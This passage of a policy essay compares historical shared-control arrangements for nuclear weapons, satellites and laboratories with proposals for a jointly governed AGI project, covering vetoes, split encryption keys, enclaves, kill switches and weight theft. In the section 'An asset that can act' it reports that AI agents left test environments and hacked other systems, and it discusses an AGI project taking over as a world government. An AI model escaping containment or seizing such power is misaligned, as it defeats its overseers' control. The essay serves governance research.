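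Renegotiation helped Intelsat, whose members cut the American vote to 40 per cent and kept the organisation going for another 28 years. But ITER has kept all seven of its members even though they can change its main terms only by unanimous agreement. Renegotiation can also strip the weaker party of its rights, as it did to Britain in 1948. Much depends on whose alternatives to a deal have improved since the last one. By 1971 Intelsat's smaller members were more valuable as partners than they had been in 1964, whereas by 1948 the United States had its own bombs and Britain still had none.

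The last explanation, that sharing survives when nobody has to use the asset, fits only some of the cases. No government has ever had to decide whether to let its pilots drop one of NATO's bombs, so that decision has never split the alliance. But CERN's accelerators, Urenco's centrifuges and Intelsat's satellites ran constantly, and the Quebec clause survived the use of the bomb in 1945 and ended in peacetime. Rare use probably matters most for weapons, because one decision could be catastrophic and partners may have opposite interests in it, whereas a partner that loses a scheduling dispute at a laboratory can raise it again the next year.

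None of the six explains every case, but the vetoes that lasted usually rested on something the veto-holder supplied. A NATO host provides the runway and the pilots, and Urenco's governments control the territory where its original plants stand. Britain's 1943 veto, which did not last, rested only on a promise. Even a firm veto does not guarantee that an arrangement will last. British crews could stop any Thor launch, but the missiles were gone within six years.

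### Why would the strongest party accept limits?

*After Victory* (Ikenberry 2000) offers a theory of why a dominant state would share power. A state that wins a major war suddenly has much more power than the others. It can dominate them, abandon them, or build institutions that turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order. Weaker states will join only if they stop fearing domination and abandonment, so the leader accepts some limits on its power. In return, the others commit to rules that suit the leader and may still hold after its lead has shrunk.

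Ikenberry expects this bargain to be most likely when the gap in power is large and the states are democracies, whose commitments he thinks are harder to reverse. Intelsat fits this account well, because the Americans used a temporary lead to secure a single global system on their terms. The early nuclear cases are a poor match. In 1946 the United States had a monopoly on the bomb and a democratic ally in Britain, yet Congress cut off cooperation. The Quebec clause was also a secret between two leaders, so it lacked the public and legislative backing that is supposed to make a democracy's promises durable.

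Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised the book but doubted that such "binding institutions" effectively limit a dominant state. Glaser (2019) went further, arguing that a powerful state cannot effectively prevent itself from using force when the stakes are high enough, so its allies should take little comfort from its membership in an institution. In his view, a shared threat explains most of NATO's Cold War cohesion without a theory of self-restraint.

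The cases suggest that each side is right about different decisions. Institutions constrained the United States on slow, repeated questions such as Intelsat's budgets, where it would have lost partners by ignoring the rules. But on nuclear use, the United States ended the one general veto it had granted, the Quebec clause, within five years, and it later refused to let a NATO committee block a use that the President had approved. Both decisions fit Glaser's argument, since the stakes are highest in nuclear war.

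In an interview with Maben (2026), *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, Ikenberry himself judged a collapse of the American-led order more likely than he had in 2018. He still called its institutions "very hard to kill", and noted that the United States cannot formally leave NATO without an act of Congress, though a president could hollow the alliance out. Nuclear sharing is especially vulnerable to this because the United States could withdraw its bombs without the hosts' consent.

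### Voting and exit rules

Ikenberry's theory concerns whether a strong state will join an institution. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, try to explain the rules it will have. They assume that governments choose rules deliberately to solve particular problems, and that over the long run members must gain from an institution or they will abandon it. Several of their conjectures bear on shared control:

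- Each member has less individual control as the number of members grows.
- Members that contribute more get more control.
- Vetoes become more common when governments are unsure how things will turn out, because a veto protects them from surprises.
- Uncertainty also makes governments want flexible terms, such as escape clauses or a date for renegotiation.

Urenco's three governments each have a veto, while CERN, with many more members, decides most things by majority, which fits the first conjecture. ITER's seven members kept vetoes over the largest decisions about a machine that nobody had built before, as the third would suggest. Intelsat matches the second because votes followed investment, and the fourth because its first agreement required the members to negotiate a new one. Britain had an escape clause that let it use its Polaris missiles alone when "supreme national interests" were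 at stake.

CERN fits the second conjecture poorly. Its members pay in proportion to national income but have one vote each. Perhaps the larger countries accepted this because physics results were open to everyone and they could refuse to pay for optional programmes. That explanation is plausible, but it is easy to invent one for any exception. Koremenos and colleagues present their conjectures as tendencies that hold only if other conditions stay the same, and they accept that governments often misjudge what they need. Their theory is better at explaining why an institution has certain rules than at predicting how long it will last.

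Exit rules have affected survival less than one might expect. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* studied departures between 1815 and 2014. A single departure can make little difference to how long an organisation lasts, but several raise the risk that it dies. When a region's dominant state leaves, the remaining members sometimes respond with reforms that strengthen the organisation. Euratom continued after Britain left, and NATO set up the Nuclear Planning Group the same year France left its military command. CERN makes leaving easy and ITER makes it expensive, but neither has had a wave of departures.

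### Too few cases, and one question nobody has tested

The 12 cases are too few to test all 64 combinations of six explanations that can each be true or false. Most cases also fit several explanations. NATO's bombs have stayed in American custody, protected allies that could not protect themselves and never been used, and the alliance has faced an outside threat for most of its history. We cannot tell from the record which of these mattered most, or whether the arrangement needed all of them.

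The cases are also not independent. The United States was the strongest party in eight of the twelve, and officials learned from earlier arrangements when they designed later ones. The Nuclear Planning Group succeeded partly because the Multilateral Force had just failed. Patterns in this history may therefore reflect American law and politics during the Cold War more than how sharing works in general.

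Survivors also get more attention than failures. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni notes that the large literature on why NATO outlived the Cold War contains few comparisons with alliances that dissolved. The Baruch Plan and the Multilateral Force failed, but they are unusually famous, with thousands of pages of published records. Proposals that officials dropped after one meeting are much harder to find, and they might show that sharing fails more often than these twelve cases suggest.

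How long an arrangement lasted is also a poor measure of its success. ITER has kept all its members but has not yet produced a working reactor. The Quebec clause was short-lived, but the Americans honoured it before the only two nuclear attacks in history.

Britain consented, so nobody found out what the Americans would have done if it had refused. No host government under attack has had to decide whether to ground its nuclear-armed aircraft, and no president has had to decide whether to wait for an ally's approval or fire without it.

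## What do proposals for a jointly controlled AGI project borrow from these cases?

Nobody can yet test a shared veto on AGI either. As of December 2026, no multinational AGI project exists, and private companies lead the field, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The nearest official step to a jointly controlled AGI project came on 2 December, when seven European countries launched EFAI, the European Future AI Lab, though it is not a project to build AGI. The Élysée's press release *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes it as a public-private venture in sovereign AI research. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion and expects work to start in the second quarter of 2027. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays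 européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). In October the United States and 16 other countries endorsed a looser initiative, also not a joint AGI project, to speed up science with AI and widen researchers' access to computing, as IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) reports.

### An Intelsat for AGI

In January 2026, William MacAskill, who wrote the 2025 study of Intelsat with Rose Hadshar, drew on that history to propose an "Intelsat for AGI". His Forethought note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, includes a draft treaty in plain English. He calls the note work in progress and expects many details to be wrong, but he wanted a plan specific enough to criticise.

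MacAskill wants the project to have a monopoly on developing AGI, at least temporarily, so that it could slow down for a few months at a dangerous point without a rival overtaking it. He also wants to prevent any single country, including the United States, from gaining sole control of systems far more capable than people.

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, despite its importance to that industry, to improve the chances that China joins. Taiwan and China could both become ordinary members later.

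Members would invest in the project and share its profits. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 per cent. All countries in good standing would share another 10 per cent, half of it in equal portions and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to governments and companies, but companies would get no votes.

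In return, members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, about 50 times the usual estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Non-member countries that also held back from such runs would get cheap access to some models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut off AI-related trade with countries that did not hold back. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than those companies would otherwise attempt.

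The small founding group, the votes tied to investment, the American majority, the contractors and the interim agreement all come directly from Intelsat. Members would have to negotiate permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. That timing is risky for the smaller members. America's allies in Intelsat got better terms in 1971 because they had become more valuable as partners, but a country that already had AGI might need its partners less.

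Intelsat was easy to share partly because the Pentagon had separate satellites. MacAskill's plan would also remove that condition. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, and the American armed forces would depend on a system that other governments could vote not to deploy.

MacAskill thinks the United States might still join because it would share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Other founders could also threaten to withhold chips or chip-making machines, or to close their markets to American AI. He thinks these threats might not need to be very credible, since the United States would give up so little by joining. However, an arrangement in which the United States gives up little would also leave its partners with little control.

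### Who could act and who could block

The United States could settle ordinary questions alone, because they would need only a simple majority of votes. Major decisions, such as what values to train into a model, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine).

Companies' shares carry no votes, and the project would sell its equity in stages. If only the nine founders voted, the United States would have 52 of the 67 votes, or 78 per cent, and would pass the two-thirds test by itself. It would lose that power only when all other governments together held more than 26 votes. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders together would have 67 votes out of 100, barely two thirds.

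So at the start, only the rule about founders would restrain the United States on major decisions. That rule is in MacAskill's main proposal but not in his draft treaty, which requires only two thirds of the votes. A government negotiating from the draft should insist on restoring the rule.

| Decision | Rule | Smallest group that could act | Who could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Majority of votes | The United States | The United States |
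| Major, main proposal | Two thirds of votes and six founders | The United States and five other founders, with extra votes if needed | The United States; any four founders; other governments with over a third of votes |
| Major, draft treaty | Two thirds of votes | The United States, while others hold no more than 26 votes | The United States; other governments with over a third of votes |
| Decrypting the weights | Six founders | Any six founders | Any four founders |

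The four chip-supplying founders could block a major decision together, and so could the four English-speaking allies. The United States would need at least one founder from outside its intelligence partnership to reach six.

Decryption follows a different rule from voting. Any six of the nine founders could unlock the model, and 28 of the 84 possible groups of six leave out the United States. Six allies could therefore unlock it without American consent, even though they would hold less than 15 per cent of the equity and could not win a vote to deploy it.

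### Splitting a key

MacAskill proposes that the project encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, "if technically feasible". The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a secret in 1979. His threshold scheme divides the secret into n shares so that any k of them can recover it, while fewer than k reveal nothing about it.

Suppose the secret is 5, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random number, say 3, and uses the line 5 + 3x modulo 11 (the remainder after dividing by 11).

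| Holder | Value of the line | Share |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 8 |
| x = 2 | 5 + 6 = 11 | 0 |
| x = 3 | 5 + 9 = 14 | 3 |

Any two points determine the line. Holders 1 and 2 see a change of 0 − 8 = −8 in one step, which is 3 modulo 11, so they go back one step from 8 and get 8 − 3 = 5. Holders 2 and 3 see a change of 3 in one step, so they go back two steps from 0 and get −6, which is also 5 modulo 11. Holders 1 and 3 see a change of 3 − 8 = −5 over two steps, which is 6 modulo 11, or 3 per step, so they also get 8 − 3 = 5.

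One holder alone learns nothing about the secret. Holder 1 knows that the line passes through 8, but each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one such line, and all 11 are equally likely.

A six-of-nine version uses a curve that takes six points to determine, and a far larger modulus. The founders would also split the key that encrypts the weights instead of the weights themselves, because each share is as long as the secret. Splitting a one-terabyte file would produce nine one-terabyte files, while a typical key is only 32 bytes long.

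The founders could make decryption match the voting rule by splitting the key into two numbers that add up to it. They could give one to the United States and share the other among the remaining eight so that any five could recover it. Unlocking the model would then require the United States and at least five of the others.

### Where the lock comes off

To run a model, chips multiply its inputs by its weights, and they normally need the weights unencrypted to do this. Operators can encrypt the weights in storage and on their way to a data centre, but the machines decrypt them before running the model. The weights are also unencrypted while the contractor is training the model. Once six founders had approved decryption, whoever ran the machines could copy the weights without further permission.

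Coded locks on bombs also stop working as a control once the codes are out. But a bomb can stay locked for decades, while a model in daily use has to be unlocked every day. Cryptographers can compute on data without decrypting it, but their methods have been far too slow for large models.

Protected hardware offers a partial answer. Some processors have a secure enclave, a sealed area whose memory the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read, and Nvidia has offered a version on its AI chips since the H100 generation. With a threshold scheme, the chip could send each founder a signed report showing what software it is running. Founders who approve would send back their shares of the key, encrypted so that only that chip can read them. The chip would rebuild the key and decrypt the weights inside the enclave, so the operator would see only the model's inputs and outputs. If the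 key expired every day, any four founders could stop the model by refusing to renew the key.

This protects the weights better against hackers and dishonest staff than against a government that controls the data centre. In 2025 researchers extracted secrets from the enclaves of Intel and AMD server processors with inexpensive equipment attached to the memory. The manufacturers generally don't promise protection against such physical attacks. A government that seized a data centre would have better equipment and more time. The founders would also have to trust the chip's maker, and most advanced AI chips come from American companies subject to American law.

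Researchers have proposed building stronger controls into the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes multiparty control, in which chips would start a large training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. Belfield compares this to "distributing a veto". The paper also describes remote enforcement, in which a chip would slow down or stop unless its certificate was regularly renewed.

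*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND study which concluded that such controls were possible in principle but might take several years to deploy. It also cites an estimate that a convincing prototype of a more flexible version would take about 18 months of concentrated work. A project that began in 2026 would therefore realistically have to start with split keys and existing enclaves. In 1962 Wiesner listed locks that could defeat a foreign power among the hardest to build, and they are still the hard part for AI.

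### Switching off the data centres

The Forethought plan has a second safeguard against American defection. Half of the project's computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches. MacAskill does not specify whether one leader could use a switch alone. If so, any founder, even New Zealand, could stop the project, and would have the kind of veto that made the Multilateral Force look useless as a deterrent.

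In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests giving each of M countries a cryptographic key with which it regularly sends signed messages to the data centres. The machines keep running only while messages from at least N countries arrive. With nine founding countries, setting N at 4 would let any six stop the project, because their refusal would leave only three messages. Setting N at 6 would let any four stop it.

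The threshold also protects against accidental shutdowns. Suppose each country's message gets through with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The data centres would stop 37 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁹) if they needed all nine messages, but only about 0.06 per cent of the time if they needed six. The always/never dilemma would remain, because an enemy could still halt the project by cutting several countries' communications at once.

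Remote switches also conflict with security. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centres cut off from outside networks to prevent theft, and points out that this rules out remote shutdown. In her design, even the President would have to give the shutdown order to a designated person on the project's staff. Foreign founders could solve this by posting their own officers in each data centre, much as the Americans did at the Thor bases in Britain. But a Thor missile couldn't be launched without the American officer's key, whereas the host government of a data centre could remove the foreign officers and bypass their switch.

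The allied data centres are probably the stronger safeguard. A founder could cut the power to machines on its own territory without any special device, just as a NATO host can keep its own aircraft on the ground. This would not give it a veto, because it could not stop the American half of the computing. But if the United States defected, it would probably lose the other half and perhaps its access to the weights.

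### A laboratory or a fighter jet

The phrase "CERN for AI" covers several ideas, including a public research centre, a laboratory for AI safety and a joint attempt to build AGI. Supporters first point out that the largest AI training runs, like CERN's accelerators, cost more than any university can afford. Belfield accepts the comparison on cost but thinks it fails on security, because CERN's research has no significant military use, while a stolen AI model could be dangerous. Bostrom adds that an international staff, perhaps with diplomatic protection, would make espionage hard to prevent, and that the laboratory might fall behind companies.

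The failure of CERN's fusion proposal in 1958 supports these critics. A laboratory for publishable safety research would fit CERN's rules much better but would not give its members control over AGI.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), by 29 researchers and policy specialists, proposes a partnership without the two leading powers. It is addressed to "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and computing but too little to compete alone. The proposal draws on CERN, Airbus (which began as a European consortium to build airliners), ITER, Intelsat and the Human Genome Project. The partnership would have a few core facilities, contributions in kind as well as money, shared licences and a director free to act without lengthy consensus. The contributions in kind are in tension with the director's freedom, because they were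 a large part of what constrained ITER's directors.

The blueprint's figures show how much the partners would have to pool. In October 2025 the known large AI clusters in the United States held the equivalent of about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, almost 14 times the 79,000 in the other six G7 countries. The blueprint projects that a leading cluster will cost $10.8 billion in 2027 and $20.6 billion in 2028. EFAI's initial funding is roughly a tenth of the 2027 figure, although it will also have public computing time. Planned European centres would narrow the gap in chips, and Abecassis and colleagues argue that better methods can make up for some of the rest.

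Abecassis and colleagues argue that these countries should not rely on free models or on copying the leaders a few months later. Foreign suppliers can withdraw access, governments may stop companies from releasing their most capable models, and followers would fall further behind once AI speeds up its own development. But their plan for independence still assumes continued access to advanced chips, many of them from American companies, as they acknowledge in a note. Like Britain with Trident, the partnership would be free to use what it has but would depend on the United States for replacements.

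Belfield prefers a US-led partnership with allies and private companies. His model is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and its partner countries. Each partner's financial contribution determined how much technology it received, which subcontracts its firms could bid for and how soon it got aircraft. Compared with private and purely national projects, he ranks this design first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding an adversarial race and resistance to misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgement, and he concedes that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

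The F-35 also shows how little control junior partners may have. Turkey had been a partner for 17 years when the United States removed it from the programme in 2019 because it had bought Russian air-defence missiles. But F-35 partners own their aircraft, and the partners in Belfield's proposal would need something comparable, such as data centres on their own soil.

### A veto inside one government

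Hastings-Woodhouse considers a project that the US government would run alone, without taking a position on whether it should. She would divide control within the project instead of between states. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts. A supermajority of the board would have to approve the project's progress before and after a model's main training, before staff use the model internally, and before the project gives it access to further systems.

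She takes her precedents from American nuclear oversight, partly as warnings. In 1945 four physicists helped the Interim Committee advise the President on the atomic bomb, but their recommendations were not binding. The Department of Energy must respond to recommendations from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has overseen the weapons plants since 1989, but can reject them. She therefore wants the AGI board's votes to be binding, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's decisions on civilian power stations.

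Even junior staff could halt a training run through a designated colleague, though Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour, and the longest pauses would need the board's approval. Unlike the two-person rule, which requires two people to act together, this rule would let one person stop everyone. An employee could use it for sabotage or stop work out of unfounded fear, but Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that risk because some dangers might develop faster than a committee could meet. A board with binding authority would restrain the project's managers, but it would give other countries no say and would probably do little to reassure them.

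### Shares instead of seats

Bostrom doubts that governments need a new organisation. He proposes that one or more ordinary companies build AGI and that people, pension funds and governments around the world buy shares in them. In one example, basic shares would carry one vote each, special classes would carry 10 or 1,000, and no country could own more than about 20 per cent. Charities could own a large block on behalf of everyone else.

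Bostrom borrows from corporate law and from the methods oil and mining companies use to protect themselves in unstable countries. These companies bring in prominent local families as investors, which gives the families a reason to oppose a government seizure. Widely held shares could give American and foreign elites the same reason to protect an AGI company. Bostrom also thinks companies could start immediately, while a treaty organisation would take longer, need large public budgets and face resistance from existing AI firms.

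He answers the charge of unfairness by comparing Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. He puts the coefficient for share ownership worldwide at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. If the United States nationalised AGI and gave every American an equal stake, 4.2 per cent of the world's people would own all of it, and the coefficient would be about 0.96. The comparison is fair for money, but it does not measure who could stop a dangerous decision.

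Bostrom's plan is weaker on that question, because the host government could still forbid products, restrict exports or take over the company, whatever the shareholders voted for. He therefore adds treaties, data centres abroad and the signed messages described above. These additions bring his company closer to MacAskill's project, because foreign governments would again rely on territory and technical locks.

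Bostrom also concedes that an Intelsat for AGI would have some advantages. Governments might find it more legitimate than a foreign company, and they could avoid American taxes on their share of the profits. He thinks some states might be more willing to give up their own AI programmes for a project they ran jointly. But if a single company controlled AGI, unhappy governments might have no other supplier, unlike Intelsat's members after its privatisation.

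## Which features of these arrangements fail to carry over to AGI?

Most proposals for a joint AGI project borrow mechanisms that governments designed for bombs, nuclear fuel or satellites. Those mechanisms worked partly because of what they controlled, and AGI would differ from those things in at least seven ways. Some of the differences can be addressed well, but others would leave a partner with much less power than the original arrangement gave it.

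### A theft that leaves nothing missing

Nuclear custody depends on counting material. A stolen kilogram of plutonium leaves the plant a kilogram short, and Euratom's accounts may eventually show the loss. An inventory can't detect the theft of model weights in this way, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) says that weights fill terabytes but are trivial to copy for anyone with unrestricted access. One terabyte could leave over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes, but would take about three months if the owner capped outgoing traffic at one megabit per second.

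The nearest nuclear precedent for copying model weights is A. Q. Khan, who copied centrifuge designs and left the originals in place. Pakistan still had to buy parts and learn to make the machines, which took years. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that knowledge of weapon designs has often not been enough to produce a bomb. It also argues that published weights have no nuclear parallel, because someone with moderate expertise could use them and skip the enormous cost of training.

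The thief would still need chips to run the model, and governments can count chips. Sastry and colleagues compare a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. They add that the chip supply is more concentrated than the supply of nuclear equipment. Each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas a single company performs some steps in making advanced chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

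What a thief could do with stolen AGI weights depends on how much computing power they have. A terabyte of weights fits on thirteen Nvidia H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Two ordinary AI servers contain more than thirteen such chips, and nobody would notice them. Running enough copies to do the work of a large company or a research ministry would take data centres that show up in electricity demand and satellite images. A stolen bomb does its full damage without any such infrastructure, but a thief without data centres could do only a small part of what the model's owner could, though with AGI even that might be dangerous.

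Chips are also harder to count than nuclear fuel. They are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at borders can't find them, and the stock changes quickly. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that pace continued and few chips wore out, 60 per cent of all capacity would be less than a year old (1 − 1/2.5) and missing from an inspector's year-old list.

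Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic. He argues that if governments prepared, for instance by developing ways to inspect chips without exposing their owners' secrets, the main difficulties of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than ones that nuclear arms control overcame. But he limits the claim to training on an industrial scale, so it doesn't cover a stolen model on two servers.

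### Asking permission a billion times a day

A permissive action link controls the use of nuclear weapons, which no government has used in war since 1945. Officers can spend several minutes on checks before an act they expect never to carry out. People would use AGI continuously, and the two-person rule does not work at that volume. With the illustrative figures used earlier for a crew whose errors are weakly correlated, both people make an error about once in a million occasions. A billion requests a day would then produce about a thousand joint failures a day. If each approval took ten seconds, each of the two keys would also need about 347,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day.

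Using a model also puts its weights at risk. Sella Nevo, the lead author of a RAND study on protecting weights, told AI Frontiers that nobody has a reliable way to connect a model to the internet and be sure that outsiders cannot extract sensitive information from it. By contrast, he said, decades of testing have shown that people can use cryptographic keys 100 million times without revealing them.

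Partners could instead require joint approval only for the few decisions that remain rare. Forethought's plan for an international project, for example, requires a special majority only for major decisions. Similarly, after Edward Snowden leaked its files in 2013, the US National Security Agency began requiring two authorised people to sign off on high-risk tasks and decisions about sensitive data, but not on routine work. Nevo thinks that most work at an AI company would not need direct access to a leading model's full weights, so the strictest rules would affect only small groups.

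Urenco's customers run their centrifuges every day without asking permission but may not open them. This arrangement protects the technology better than it controls how people use it. A government with permission to deploy a model could use it for something its partners had never discussed. Partners would know at once if an ally had fired a nuclear weapon, but they would learn of a misused model only from records that the user might control.

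### What a veto costs

Stopping AGI would cause immediate economic losses, whereas most voters in a NATO host country would notice no loss if it grounded its nuclear aircraft. In its study of Intelsat, Forethought puts the satellite communications market at about $23 billion and the AI market at more than $600 billion. A veto that halted a market the size of the AI market for a month would cost about $50 billion.

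The partners would not share that loss equally. Under the Forethought plan, the eight founders other than the United States would own about 2 per cent each on average, so one of them would bear about $1 billion of the loss and everyone else $49 billion. ITER has the same problem, because a member that delivers parts late pays only a fraction of the cost of the delay. A small founder could use its veto carelessly, or sell its consent, with little loss to itself. The largest member would have a strong reason to look for a way round the veto.

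Forethought's study argues that large benefits make agreement easier, because even a small fraction of them would be worth a great deal. This gives countries a good reason to join a project, but it does little to help members settle a later disagreement about whether to stop.

A more practical answer is to decide on the current model and its successor separately. Members could keep selling the current model while they argued about the next, so a veto would deprive them only of the next model's improvements. CERN's older accelerators kept running while its members disputed where to build a new one. But CERN had no rival that could overtake it in a few months, as an AGI project might.

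### How long a lead lasts

The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years. The closest available measure of such a lead in AI is how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best commercial ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that puts old and new models on one scale to find, for each leading open-weight model, the day a publicly available commercial model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that.

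Other estimates are somewhat longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured the cybersecurity gap for Epoch AI in October 2026, when the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months across general abilities since January 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), counted five months between Anthropic's announcement of its first model with strong cyber abilities and the release of comparable open-weight models.

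| Follower | What it matched | Time behind |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, August 1949 | First American bomb test, July 1945 | 4.1 years |
| Britain, October 1952 | The same test | 7.2 years |
| France, February 1960 | The same test | 14.6 years |
| China, October 1964 | The same test | 19.3 years |
| GLM-5.3 | Best closed models in cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Amazon Ergo | Commercial model with the same general score | 177 days |
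| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Commercial model with the same general score | 93 days |

The Soviet Union took about 16 times as long as Kimi to catch up. The comparison is loose, since a first bomb is a single event, while benchmark scores keep rising. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real gap could be larger.

A secret project might keep its lead longer than a company that sells its model. Rivals who can question a large model can train a small one to imitate its answers, as OpenAI has suggested the Chinese company DeepSeek did. They could not do this with a model they could not question. But secrecy has a poor record. In Hatz's review of the nuclear analogy, Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even wartime security would leave rivals close behind.

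A veto over today's best model would therefore lose much of its value within a year, when anyone might be able to download something as good. Partners would do better to share control of the chips that train the next model, because chips can't be copied and leaked as model weights can. A short lead over freely available models also makes security easier in one respect, since a thief who needed three months to copy the weights would end up with something not much better than the free alternative.

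A project that was three months ahead could not pause for four months without losing its lead, unless its rivals paused too. Forethought's plan relies on larger training runs and inducements to other countries to prevent this, but both would have to work before the pause began.

### An asset that can act

A warhead in a bunker does nothing until someone fires it, so the guards, coded locks and paired officers all protect it from people. AI agents, by contrast, have left their test environments and hacked other systems, according to 2026 disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic described in Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Greek summary of a Bloomberg report. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by early December the European Commission was assessing the companies' replies to its questions and could open formal investigations that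 month.

Splitting a key among several governments would not help here, because the owners already had full authority to run the agents. Locking models to approved chips would not stop a model from misbehaving on one of those chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends this method, but describes it as a way to delay or gate deployment, not as a full safeguard against losing control.

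Nuclear power stations are a better precedent than bombs because a reactor, like an AGI, can do things its operators did not intend. Engineers surround it with barriers that work whatever the cause of the accident, and regulators expect the operator to show beforehand that the risk is low enough. Several of the works Hatz reviewed recommend similar rules for AI companies. However, a reactor cannot look for a way around its containment, as an AGI might.

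The disclosures also show how much outsiders depend on the owner for information. In 1960 the State Department vouched for American custody of weapons at bases without knowing the custody arrangements there. Foreign partners in an AGI project would be similarly dependent unless they had their own staff inside it.

### Partners the leader no longer needs

In the 1950s the United States needed European runways within range of the Soviet Union, and the Soviet arsenal was a reason to keep its allies close. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) describes a scenario in which an AGI project might stop needing anyone. AGI speeds up AI research so much that the first project to build it soon has superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people. The project could then automate most of the economy, build an army and disarm other countries, and would in effect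 be a world government.

They call this speculative. Its likelihood depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid progress lasts and how far the project can go without outside suppliers. Reliance on suppliers gives partners some hope. Forethought's Intelsat study notes that the United States depends more on allies for AI than it did for satellites, because the Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese company TSMC currently provide irreplaceable parts of the chip supply chain. Other governments could withhold these parts or, at the extreme, threaten strikes on data centres.

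That leverage would shrink once the United States had its own chip industry, or enough chips to build AGI, much as Britain's shrank before it gave up its wartime veto in 1948. Partners in an AGI project would need to secure their terms early and in a form that lasted after their leverage shrank. Hosting machines on their own territory and holding shares of an encryption key would last better than having votes.

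If followers keep catching up within months, as they have so far, no project will be able to do without partners. A project could manage alone only if its lead began to grow. The benchmark gaps to date don't rule that out, because they come from a period when people still did much of the research.

### Companies, not governments

Governments owned the nuclear weapons they negotiated over, whereas companies own today's leading AI models and nearly all the chips that run them. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this with nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, where states were involved from early on. The American government had developed much of the early satellite technology, for example, and in the 1960s it had a monopoly on the rockets.

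A government that wanted to share AGI would first have to get hold of it, through a contract, a law or a takeover. It would also have to deal with several companies, since a veto over one company's model would not restrict its competitors. By contrast, the United States had a single bomb project to share or withhold in 1945.

Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that the private sector may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights without official help. This gives Washington a reason to seek access to AI companies, and it can offer them security help in return.

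Private ownership may suit foreign partners, because a regulator can punish a company more easily than a state. The European Commission could fine OpenAI or Anthropic up to 3 per cent of annual sales, according to Stanciuc, but it has no such power over the Pentagon. MacAskill and Hadshar add that a company is the owner least likely to become a world government, because its own government has far more force and could seize the company.

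They still prefer a government-led project because, they argue, company boards were not designed to hold political power. They also expect the American government to step in eventually, and fear that it would do so hastily and without allies. If they are right, the European Commission could lose its hold over the companies when it mattered most, so allied governments have reason to settle terms with Washington before a takeover.

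### What does carry over

The historical vetoes that lasted usually rested on something physical that the veto-holder supplied. AI has a physical bottleneck in its chips. Belfield describes chips that apply the dual-key principle by requiring every party's approval to start a large training run. Sastry and colleagues liken such chips to permissive action links, and worry about the veto power they would create.

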